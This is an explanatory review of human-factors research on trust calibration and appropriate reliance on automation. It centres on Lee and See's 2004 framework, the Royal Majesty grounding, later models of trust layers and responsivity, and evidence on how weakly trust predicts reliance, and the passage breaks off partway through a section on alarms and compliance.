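# Trust calibration and appropriate reliance: Lee and See's framework and its successors

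## What did Lee and See mean by trust, reliance and calibration?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how well the machine performs. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, use the term to explain why operators sometimes follow a failing system and sometimes switch off a good one. Appropriate reliance concerns behaviour, and means using a system when that helps with the task and doing without it otherwise. Both ideas came from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers, and researchers who study advice from AI systems have since adopted them.

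Much of the shared vocabulary goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). John D. Lee and Katrina A. See, engineers at the University of Iowa, reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines, and advised designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." To follow this advice, designers need to know what trust is and what makes a given amount of it appropriate.

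### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See begin with accidents. In one, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into the ground. In another, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground near Nantucket Island in June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone. The autopilot could not detect the switch. It stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted slowly off its track. Lee and See write that the drift lasted 24 hours, but the Safety Board's figure is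 more than 34, practically the whole voyage.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the faulty display. A second radio-navigation system, Loran-C, was working, but the Board concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two. The receiver's only warning was a one-second beep and a few very small letters on a screen in the chart room. On the last evening, lookouts reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The Board thought that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed a second source of position. Its list of probable causes starts with overreliance on the automation, but also includes poor training, deficiencies in the design of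 the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. Misplaced trust is only part of that explanation, so the case is a less pure example of it than it appears in a one-sentence summary.

As an example of the opposite failure, Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 field research in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up the potential benefits of using them.

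Lee and See call these two failures misuse and disuse, terms they take from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper classifying good and bad uses of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which false alarms commonly cause. When a dangerous condition is rare, most alarms from even a sensitive detector may be false, and designers often set the alarm threshold without considering that rarity. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must then work with it.

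Lee and See adopt only the terms misuse and disuse, and they describe misuse a little differently, as people inadvertently violating critical assumptions and relying on the automation inappropriately. The earlier term, "overreliance", suggests too much use, whereas violating an assumption (for instance, that the position on the screen comes from satellites) depends on when a person relies on the automation. Two officers could use the same autopilot for the same number of hours, and only one of them might misuse it.

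Lee and See place trust between the machine and the operator's choice to use it. Bonnie Muir had already applied the idea of calibration to trust in 1987, borrowing it from engineers, who calibrate a gauge until its reading agrees with the quantity it measures. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019) describe Muir's ideal in its strict form, in which the user's trust matches exactly what the system can do, so the user neither misuses nor disuses it. Lee and See also want trust to match the machine, but they link that match less strictly to behaviour, writing that inappropriate reliance depends "in part" on how well trust fits the machine.

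### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and leaves that individual vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person, so long as it acts on the world on someone's behalf. Because the definition refers to goals, trust is relevant only when a person depends on the agent for something they want to get done. Uncertainty matters because an operator who understood a controller completely and could predict its every output would have little need for trust. Lee and See think that trust guides people when the machinery is too complex to understand that well and when written procedures don't cover what happens.

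Reliance is the behaviour of using the system. Lee and See mostly treat it as binary, with the automation either engaged or disengaged, because this makes misuse and disuse easier to discuss. They concede that real reliance is often a matter of degree, since automation can combine many modes.

Lee and See insisted that trust is an attitude in response to a disagreement among researchers of the time about what kind of thing it is. Some defined trust as an expectancy, for example that one can count on another person's word. Others defined it as a willingness. In the most widely used definition, published in 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman described trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Lee and See counted 203 citations of that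 article by April 2003, far more than for any other on the subject. A few researchers went further and identified trust with the state of risk into which people put themselves by acting.

Lee and See use a framework from social psychology, developed by Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, that links beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Information and experience shape beliefs. An attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs, and it involves feeling as well as calculation. Attitudes lead people to form intentions, which they act on as far as circumstances allow. Suppose a month of logs leads a plant operator to believe that an automatic pump controller keeps the temperature within limits. The operator's favourable evaluation of the controller, based on that belief, is trust. The plan to leave the pump on automatic tonight is an intention, and leaving it on automatic is reliance. Lee and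 See spend most of the rest of their article on what such beliefs are based on and how the attitude grows and decays.

Lee and See also use the chain to argue against the rival definitions. Willingness belongs to the third link, and it depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of setting the system up, as well as on trust. An operator who hands over a task because other alarms are sounding is willing to rely on the automation but trusts it no more than before. Another operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who defines trust as willingness will count all these influences as trust. Defining trust as an act is worse, because it makes the question of whether trust affects reliance meaningless.

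This is a good argument for keeping causes separate. It is a weaker argument that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were wrong about what people ordinarily mean by trust, and Lee and See still include vulnerability as a condition. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people select among AI advisers, still describes trust in the older way, as a willingness to accept vulnerability, and distinguishes it from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice. So one can separate trust from reliance without accepting Lee and See's view of what trust is. How strongly trust predicts reliance is a question for experiments.

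### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude towards a system, and calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability. Capability, which they also call trustworthiness, is how well the system performs the task in given conditions. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Distrust in this technical sense does not imply suspicion or hostility, so a person may think quite well of an excellent system and still distrust it.

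Lee and See draw the relationship as a graph, with capability along the horizontal axis and trust up the vertical one. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal, and the label there reads "calibrated trust", leading to appropriate use. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse. Below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. (The caption is more careful than the labels and has "may lead".)

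The same graph illustrates resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With good resolution, a range of capability on the horizontal axis corresponds to an equal range of trust on the vertical axis. Resolution is poor if a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust, so that the person's trust hardly changes even when the system becomes much better or worse.

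The diagonal is meaningful only if trust and capability share a scale, but neither axis of the graph has a unit. Capability can be measured as a percentage when a system's answers are either right or wrong. Trust is harder to convert, because Lee and See define it as an evaluation that includes feeling, and a score of five on a seven-point questionnaire does not equal any particular percentage of right answers. To say that a person overtrusts a system, a researcher must first choose a conversion between the two, and a different choice might show the same person undertrusting it. This problem affects resolution less, because a researcher can see whether trust rises and falls with capability without knowing where the diagonal runs.

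Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to particular parts of a system and to particular moments. When functional specificity is high, trust reflects the capability of individual functions and modes. When it is low, the person has a single level of trust in the whole system. High temporal specificity means that trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the situation, such as the weather. If temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only the system's long-term record.

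These two terms describe the Royal Majesty case better than plain overtrust does. The officers' trust in the GPS matched its excellent record over three and a half years but did not reflect its state on that voyage. Functional specificity was also missing. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry's trade council, notes that no officer except possibly the navigator seemed fully proficient with the system, and points to their lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. People cannot hold a separate level of trust for a mode they do not know about. The main console did not help, because it looked the same whether the positions came from satellites or from dead reckoning.

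Designers can therefore improve the match between trust and capability by informing the user better or by changing the machine. Lee and See accept that in some circumstances a simpler, less capable system could be the better choice, because users can understand it well enough to trust it appropriately.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a system gives advice that is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. Clear and foggy days are equally common, so the advice is right 75% of the time overall.

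A user who trusts the system at 75% every day is perfectly calibrated on average, because their trust is 15 percentage points too low in clear weather and 15 points too high in fog, and the two errors cancel. But this user has no resolution, because their trust stays the same while the system's capability changes by 30 points between clear and foggy days.

Suppose the same user is right 70% of the time without the system, in either kind of weather. They can choose among four policies.

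| Policy | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rely on the system | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always rely on it | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Rely only in clear weather | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Rely only in fog | 70% | 60% | 65% |

A user who trusts the system at 75%, and knows that they manage 70% alone, has every reason to rely on it every day, and gets 75%. If their trust varied with the weather, they would rely on the system only in clear weather and get 80%. Better average calibration cannot recover those five points, because the user's average trust is already exactly right.

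Trust that varies by the right amount but at the wrong times can do more harm than trust that never changes. Imagine a third user whose trust swings between 90% and 60%, as it should, but a day late, so that it reflects yesterday's weather. If each day's weather is independent of the last, this user relies on the system on half of all days, and half of those are foggy. They are right 75% of the time when they rely on it and 70% when they do not, or 72.5% overall, which is worse than the user whose trust never moved. The third user's trust has poor temporal specificity, which Lee and See compare to a time delay.

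The example also shows that appropriate reliance depends on the user's own accuracy. If the user's trust matches the system's accuracy, at 90% on clear days and 60% on foggy ones, a user who is right 50% of the time without the system should always rely on it. One who is right 70% of the time should rely on it only on clear days, and one who is right 95% of the time should never rely on it. The user's accuracy may also vary with the weather. A person who is right 85% of the time on clear days and 55% in fog also averages 70%, but should always rely on the system because it is more accurate in both conditions.

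Lee and See's graph can't show any of this, because its axes are the machine's capability and trust in the machine, with none for the operator's own ability. The label that connects calibrated trust with appropriate use holds only if that ability stays fixed. In their text, Lee and See do list self-confidence among the attitudes that combine with trust to form an intention to rely. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) more directly treats misuse and disuse as bad choices between an automated and a manual way of doing the job, and identifies misjudging the value of the alternatives as one cause. On this view, a person can judge the machine perfectly and still misuse it because they underrate their own ability.

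### Appropriate reliance without a definition

Lee and See subtitled their article "Designing for Appropriate Reliance" but did not formally define appropriate reliance in it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, also notes that Lee and See give examples of inappropriate reliance, such as misuse and disuse, but do not define appropriate reliance.

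Several remarks in the article suggest what a definition of appropriate reliance would have to cover. Bad weather or poor maintenance can degrade a machine until relying on it becomes inappropriate. The effort of configuring and engaging a system can also make reliance inappropriate, even when the system is very capable and the operator trusts it. But Lee and See also say it may be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be wrong, because monitoring it takes effort too.

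Lee and See seem to lean towards judging reliance as a policy rather than by the outcome of each decision, though they never quite say so. In the invented example, the user who relies on the system only in clear weather follows the best policy that knowledge of the weather permits, but the system still misleads them on one clear day in ten. Judged by that day's outcome, their reliance is a mistake, even though it is appropriate as a policy. Researchers on AI advice, who usually score people one decision at a time, have had to be more explicit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of their measures, identifies three main views of appropriate reliance and finds only limited research on whether those views are valid across domains.

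## How does trust form and change?

A person's trust can match a system's capability only if the person has evidence of what the system can do. Lee and See sort this evidence into performance, process and purpose. They then describe how people take in the evidence and how their decisions to rely on a system affect what evidence they see next.

### Performance, process and purpose

Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably and predictably it has achieved the operator's goals so far. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as intended. For an operator deciding whether to trust an automatic pump controller, a month of temperature logs is information about performance. The controller's use of a single thermometer to set the flow is information about process, and its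 being designed for steady running, not start-up, is information about purpose.

People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator who understands the algorithm can estimate how the pump will behave in conditions where it hasn't been used, and an operator who has seen only good logs may guess that the algorithm is sound. Lee and See report that trust based on several kinds of information can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile. The officers of the Royal Majesty had plenty of evidence about their GPS receiver's performance but little about its process.

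The three kinds of information correspond to the three grounds for trust between people in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 article: ability, integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts) and benevolence (having intentions that align with the other person's). Performance corresponds closely to ability. Process corresponds more loosely to integrity, because a person whose principles are known is fairly predictable in a new situation, and so is an algorithm the operator understands.

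Purpose and benevolence are the weakest pair, because automation has no intentions. Lee and See call this difficulty fundamental, since loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people tend to attribute motives to machines anyway, particularly to machines that talk. This answer supports only part of the analogy. Purpose, as they define it, concerns whether someone is using the machine for its intended job, and a controller can do that job without anyone feeling goodwill toward the operator.

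Trust between people is also reciprocal, because each person knows that the other is judging them. Lee and See describe an experiment, published in 2000, in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested whether this matters. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants who thought that they themselves seemed untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but no more likely to delegate to the machine. Trust predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the human. One possible explanation is that people feel solely responsible for what a machine does, but share responsibility with a colleague.

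Trust in machines can also develop in a different order from trust in people. Research on couples suggested that trust begins with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith, and Muir expected trust in machines to follow the same course. In their 1996 experiments, Muir and Moray instead found that faith came first, after operators had read a description of what the automation was for. Lee and See conclude that trust grows from whatever information arrives first, rather than passing through performance, process and purpose as stages. With a new machine, that information is often a statement of its purpose.

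### Reasoning, analogy and feeling

The same information can affect trust differently depending on how a person processes it. Lee and See distinguish analytic, analogical and affective processes.

In the analytic process, a person uses evidence to estimate what they will gain or lose by relying on the system. Lee and See think this is a useful standard for how much trust a system deserves, but a poor description of how people come to trust, since even experts seldom calculate this way.

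The analogical process takes less effort. People judge a system by its category, by rules or by what others say about it, much as they trust an engineer because of the profession's training and regulation. False alarms usually slow people's responses to an alarm, but in a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, gossip that understated how often the alarm was false counteracted this effect. This trust can collapse in abnormal conditions, when people can no longer predict a system's behavior from its category.

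Lee and See consider the affective, or emotional, process the most powerful. In their diagram, feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. Their main evidence comes from neurology. In a gambling task, healthy people showed a change in skin conductance before making risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could say which ones were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse, though their reasoning was intact. These experiments used cards and money, so they support the role of emotion in choice generally, and its role in trusting a machine only by extension. Zuboff's field research is closer to the subject. A boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour, sound and smell told her that being away from those cues felt uncomfortable after the plant brought in computers.

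### The feedback loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop:

1. Trust, together with influences such as workload and self-confidence, leads a person to use the system or to leave it off.
2. That choice affects how much of the system's behaviour the person can observe.
3. What the person observes changes their trust, which then affects the next choice.

An invented example shows how the loop can keep a user's trust low even after a system is repaired. Suppose that trust and capability share a scale from 0 to 100, and that trust moves a quarter of the way toward capability on every trial the user observes. Both start at 80. A fault then reduces capability to 40 for three trials, until an engineer repairs it. One user relies on the system throughout. Another switches to manual control as soon as trust falls below 60 and then cannot see what the system would have done.

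| Trial | Capability | Trust, if the user keeps relying | Trust, if the user switches to manual below 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| 4 (repaired) | 80 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| 5 | 80 | 67.0 | 56.9 |
| 6 | 80 | 70.2 | 56.9 |

Switching to manual was sensible while the fault lasted. But the second user's trust then stays at 56.9 indefinitely, although one trial with the repaired system would have raised it above 60 again. The two users had identical trust before the fault and differ only in how low their trust must fall before they take over.

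This example simplifies a model that John Lee and Neville Moray fitted to data from a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a 2021 paper on how people adjust their trust from moment to moment, describes the design.

 Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand, for 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days. The experimenters made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, who write the model as:

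T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), F indicates whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ weight performance and faults, and the φ terms carry over the effects of the previous trial. The invented example sets φ₁ to 0.75 and A₁ to 0.25, treats capability as performance, and leaves out the other terms. In both versions trust has inertia, so the effect of a fault is largest at first and fades over later trials.

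*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that failures affect trust much more than successes do, whereas the simple version also assumes that trust rises as readily as it falls. If a good trial closed only an eighth of the gap, one trial after the repair would bring the user's trust to 59.8, still too low for them to switch back. The kind of fault also matters. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small, unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because operators can learn to compensate for a constant error. An equation that contains only the system's average capability cannot reproduce that result.

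Lee and Moray found that trust did not recover fully after reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that one reason may be that a controller is hard to observe when it is switched off. This problem is specific to automation that carries out actions. When a system highlights possible targets on a screen, people who ignore its suggestions still see them, so they can notice when the system improves.

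The loop can also keep trust too high. People may monitor a highly trusted system less often, miss its occasional faults and trust it even more. Small differences in initial trust can therefore grow, as one operator uses the automation and gains confidence in it while another stays on manual control and never gains that confidence. It is less clear whether groups behave the same way. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that researchers usually assume team members' trust converges, but that the studies typically last only hours or days. They use a model to explore whether small disturbances could cause trust to end up at quite different levels over something as long as a deep-space mission.

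### Hoff and Bashir's layers

The loop explains how trust changes with use, but people also differ before they use a system. In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir published a systematic review of experiments on what makes trust vary, covering 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. In every study, people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and the researchers related some other variable to either trust as an attitude or a trust-related behaviour.

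Hoff and Bashir organised the results into three layers of trust (dispositional, situational and learned), building on earlier work by Stephen Marsh and Mark Dibben. They divided learned trust into initial trust, which a person has before using the system, and dynamic trust, which changes during use. Two 2024 papers list many of the main factors in trust: *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, on AI tools for restructuring software code, and *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, which proposes a framework for human-AI teams.

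| Layer | What it is | Main factors |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | A lasting tendency to trust automation in general | Culture, age, gender, personality |
| Situational | Trust that varies with the circumstances | Type and complexity of system, task difficulty, workload, risk; the person's self-confidence, expertise and mood |
| Initial learned | Trust in a particular system before using it | Experience of similar systems, reputation, technical knowledge |
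| Dynamic learned | Trust that changes during use | The system's performance; design features such as appearance, ease of use, transparency and level of control |

The layers can combine when someone uses an automated car. A driver who is wary of automation in general may have heard good things about a particular car and grow more confident in it over a month of use. They may still trust it less when it overtakes in heavy rain. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists overtaking, weather, light and road conditions as examples of situational influences.

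*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes the evidence for the dispositional layer as "very limited". It lists scattered findings, including that Mexicans trusted automated decision aids more than Americans did, and that older adults were both more trusting and better calibrated. A trusting disposition does not necessarily lead to misuse. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

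Lee and See's model already included predisposition, culture and reputation, but they observed that very little research had examined these factors for automation. Hoff and Bashir added evidence from a decade of experiments and distinguished more clearly between what a person brings to a system and what they learn by using it. They also identified conditions that strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance.

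The boundaries between the layers are not always clear. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues count pre-existing knowledge as a source of dispositional trust, while *Trust Calibration in IDEs* assigns it to initial learned trust. Researchers could not separate the two with a single questionnaire before first use. Workload and self-confidence are a bigger problem. In Lee and See's framework, they influence the intention to rely alongside trust, whereas in Hoff and Bashir's model they also alter trust itself. Both effects may be real, but an experimenter who records only whether people use the system cannot distinguish them.

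The model does not assign weights to the layers or specify how quickly each one changes, so it cannot be used to calculate, for instance, how many good trials would offset a bad reputation. Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis offers a partial comparison. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, they found that a robot's own characteristics, especially its performance, were more strongly associated with trust than those of the person or the environment.

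### Lee and See's design advice

If trust depends on this many things, designers can easily raise it without improving the system. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on details such as a postal address and photographs of the organisation. They also cite a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. They therefore prefer appropriate trust to greater trust, and warn designers to evaluate human-like features, such as a conversational voice, carefully.

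Most of Lee and See's other recommendations concern the three kinds of information. Designers should show the automation's past performance and how it depended on the situation. They should simplify the algorithms or show intermediate results in a form operators can follow. They should also explain the system's purpose and range of use in terms of the operator's goals. Training should cover expected reliability and intended use, and correct any gossip that misrepresents what the system can do. When a decision leaves no time for trust to play a part, Lee and See would give the automation final authority.

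They call this guidance tentative, and the experiments behind it test individual features rather than the guidance as a whole. In one, the display used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. In another, people who took over a monitoring task for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards. That fits the feedback loop, since manual control made them look at the raw information again.

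Lee and See also distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to trust appropriately. The two can conflict, because the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to follow. In the earlier weather example, a user who cannot tell that the adviser is less accurate in fog always relies on it and is right 75% of the time. A simpler adviser might be right 85% of the time in clear weather and 55% in fog, five points worse in each. If its weakness in fog were obvious, the user would rely on it only in clear weather, decide alone in fog with 70% accuracy, and be right 77.5% of the time overall, more often than with the better adviser. But if designers could make the first adviser's weakness equally obvious, the user would reach 80% without any loss of capability. Lee and See leave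 open how far better displays and training can remove the conflict in practice.

### From calibration to responsivity

All this advice treats the machine as a source of information and the person as the one who adjusts. Lee and Erin Chiou, a human factors researcher at Arizona State University, revised that view in *Trusting Automation: Designing for Responsivity and Resilience*, first published online in 2021. They argue that people increasingly work alongside automation instead of supervising it, because automation has become more capable and organisations less hierarchical. They think research on calibration neglects the relationship between people and automation, as well as outcomes for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience.

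They aim to support a continuing process of trusting, rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. They analyse that process through four concepts: the situation in which the parties make decisions, the signs they interpret (semiotics), the sequence of their interactions, and their strategies. The machine contributes responsivity, which Chiou and Jessica Lee (a different Lee) define in a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within particular goal environments.

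Under the 2004 account, the pump controller's designers would display how well it holds the temperature so that the operator could decide when to use it. But the operator might want full flow while another part of the plant needs the same steam, and an accurate reliability figure would not resolve that conflict. A responsive controller would detect the conflict, tell the operator which goal was about to be compromised, and change its plan based on the reply. Lee and See had contrasted the one-way relationship between people and machines with the mutual awareness between people. Chiou and John Lee treat influence in both directions as a design goal.

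Chiou and Jessica Lee propose five working criteria for responsivity: ability, human-centredness, collaboration, contextualisation and prioritisation. Prioritisation means that the machine puts shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of its user's when the two conflict. This creates a difficulty for Lee and See's 2004 definition, in which trust concerns an individual's own goals. A machine that met this criterion might serve the organisation well and still give its user good reason not to trust it in Lee and See's sense.

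The relational account is also much harder to test than a quarter-gap rule. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Chiou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it remained conceptual and that few empirical papers had tried to build models from it. Chiou and Jessica Lee accept that the idea needs measures that could prove it wrong, and they began by checking their criteria against published research. By September 2025, Lee, Chiou and colleagues were validating an instrument in a testbed called MASTOPIA (*Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*). Calibration is still easier to study when a system's advice is either right or wrong and the person only has to decide whether to follow it.

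## How well does trust predict reliance?

Calibrating a person's trust improves their decisions only if they act on that trust. Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and estimates of how strongly it guides reliance vary widely. In one set of experiments, a model that included trust explained up to 86% of the variation in how operators used automation, while in a review that compared different people, trust explained about 2% of the variation.

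### What else affects reliance

In Lee and See's model, a person's intention to rely on automation depends on trust, but also on self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and effort. A lack of time or a setup mistake can still keep the person from acting on that intention. Operators also experiment, knowingly giving up some performance to learn how a controller behaves, so they may switch it on before they trust it.

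Self-confidence is the influence with the most evidence. Lee and See describe a study of a vehicle navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where their self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In a 1993 experiment, Liu, Fuld and Wickens based the automation on participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, yet they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

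A heavy workload usually makes people rely more on automation, whatever they think of it. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites four studies in which people relied on automation more as their tasks became harder, and two that suggest the opposite.

### Trust and self-confidence in the pasteurisation plant

The 86% figure comes from the simulated orange juice plant that Lee and Moray used to study how trust changes after a fault. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, reports four experiments with the plant. In the second, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained from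 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how operators divided the work between manual control and the three automatic controllers. The third experiment replicated the result with different faults.

The model behind these figures had several predictors, which Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, list as the difference between trust and self-confidence, the operator's previous use of automatic control, and individual bias. Previous use could account for much of the fit, because someone who left the pump on automatic in the last trial will often do so again. Lee and See round the figures to 60% and 86% and give them straight after describing how trust recovers from a fault, so a reader could easily credit trust with the model's entire fit.

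Gao and Lee explain this inertia with a threshold. In their model, an operator's preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to automatic when this preference rises above the threshold, and back to manual when it falls below the negative of that threshold. Between those two values the operator stays in the current mode, so two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can use different modes. With a threshold of 0.27, for example, an operator on automatic whose preference falls from 0.5 to 0 stays on automatic, while an operator on manual whose preference rises from −0.5 to 0 stays on manual.

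Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a version of the plant, and the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions. In the condition they examined most closely, it accounted for 79% with a threshold of 0.27, 6% with no threshold and 4% with a threshold of 0.7. Because they chose the settings partly to fit these data, the model might predict new operators' behavior less well than it describes these operators' behavior.

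### Do more trusting people rely more?

Patton asked whether people who trust automation more also rely on it more. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's annual conference for papers on trust and dependence, Patton's term for reliance in Lee and See's broad sense. Each paper had to include both a trust questionnaire and a record of what people did, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with its advice. Patton excluded many papers because they did not report the necessary statistics.

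The mean correlation between trust and reliance across people was .15, with a range from −.23 to .71. At .15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in reliance (.15 squared). If both followed bell curves, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also show above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Patton describes .15 as a weighted average, though the dissertation's discussion gives .13. The 25 correlations in Patton's table average .145 if each counts equally and .165 if each counts in proportion to its sample. All of these figures are small, but the evidence behind them is thin and uneven:

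- The 25 correlations come from only ten papers. Chien and colleagues (2020) supply five of them and about half the total sample, apparently because the same participants appear more than once. Without that paper, the weighted average falls to .10.
- The highest correlation, .71, comes from six people in one of Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments. Another six-person correlation from the same article is −.16.
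- One paper reported a significant correlation for one kind of behaviour but gave no figure for a non-significant one, which may have raised the average slightly.

Measurement error, by contrast, pulls correlations towards zero. A brief questionnaire and a short record of behaviour are both imprecise, so the true relationship may be stronger than .15.

Patton's table also includes three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 article, each with 18 participants and slightly negative (−.17 to −.23). Research using the pasteurisation plant therefore produced both the best evidence for the influence of trust and some of the lowest correlations across people.

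Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, again found a low average correlation. They also found that, in experiments that changed the automation's reliability, higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. This ratio depends on how one converts trust ratings and rates of use to a common scale, but it suggests that a designer who measured only trust after improving a system would probably overestimate how much people's behaviour had changed.

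Patton analysed visual monitoring separately and found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation. More trusting people looked less, and trust explained nearly 10% of the variance. Lee's fourth experiment also found that operators monitored untrusted controllers more often. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the average is based on three correlations from two papers, and the strongest (−.41) comes from only six people. Patton had left out a study in which participants could click to reveal more information before accepting the advice. More trusting participants in that study checked more, and including it weakens the average correlation to −.14. Workload further complicates the relationship, because people facing a higher workload in a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues both trusted the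 automation less and looked at it less.

### How trust can matter within people but not between them

An invented example shows that the two sets of results are compatible. Three operators rate their trust and self-confidence from 1 to 10, and each uses automatic control whenever their trust exceeds their self-confidence. A fault then reduces each operator's trust by two points.

| Operator | Self-confidence | Trust before the fault | Control before | Trust after the fault | Control after |
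|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | Automatic | 2 | Manual |
| B | 5 | 6 | Automatic | 4 | Manual |
| C | 7 | 8 | Automatic | 6 | Manual |

Trust would perfectly predict reliance for any one of these operators followed over time, but a comparison of all three at either moment would show no relationship, because they behave the same way while their trust differs by up to four points. A trust rating of 4 goes with automatic control for operator A and manual control for operator B.

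Lee's model describes operators' behavior over time, and its bias terms account for lasting differences between them. Patton's average covers only differences between people and does not account for their self-confidence. In Patton's own experiments, which used a simulated warehouse and a task of detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

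Neither percentage measures how much reliance would change if a designer changed only trust. Reliance also affects trust through the feedback loop, so even a strong correlation would not show which came first.

### Alarms, compliance and mediation

Patton's average also combines two kinds of behaviour that Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, distinguished. Meyer uses "reliance" more narrowly than Lee and See do, to mean taking no action while a warning system is silent. He calls acting when it gives an alert "compliance". A night guard relies on a smoke detector in Meyer's sense by staying at the desk because it is quiet, and complies with it by evacuating the building when it sounds.

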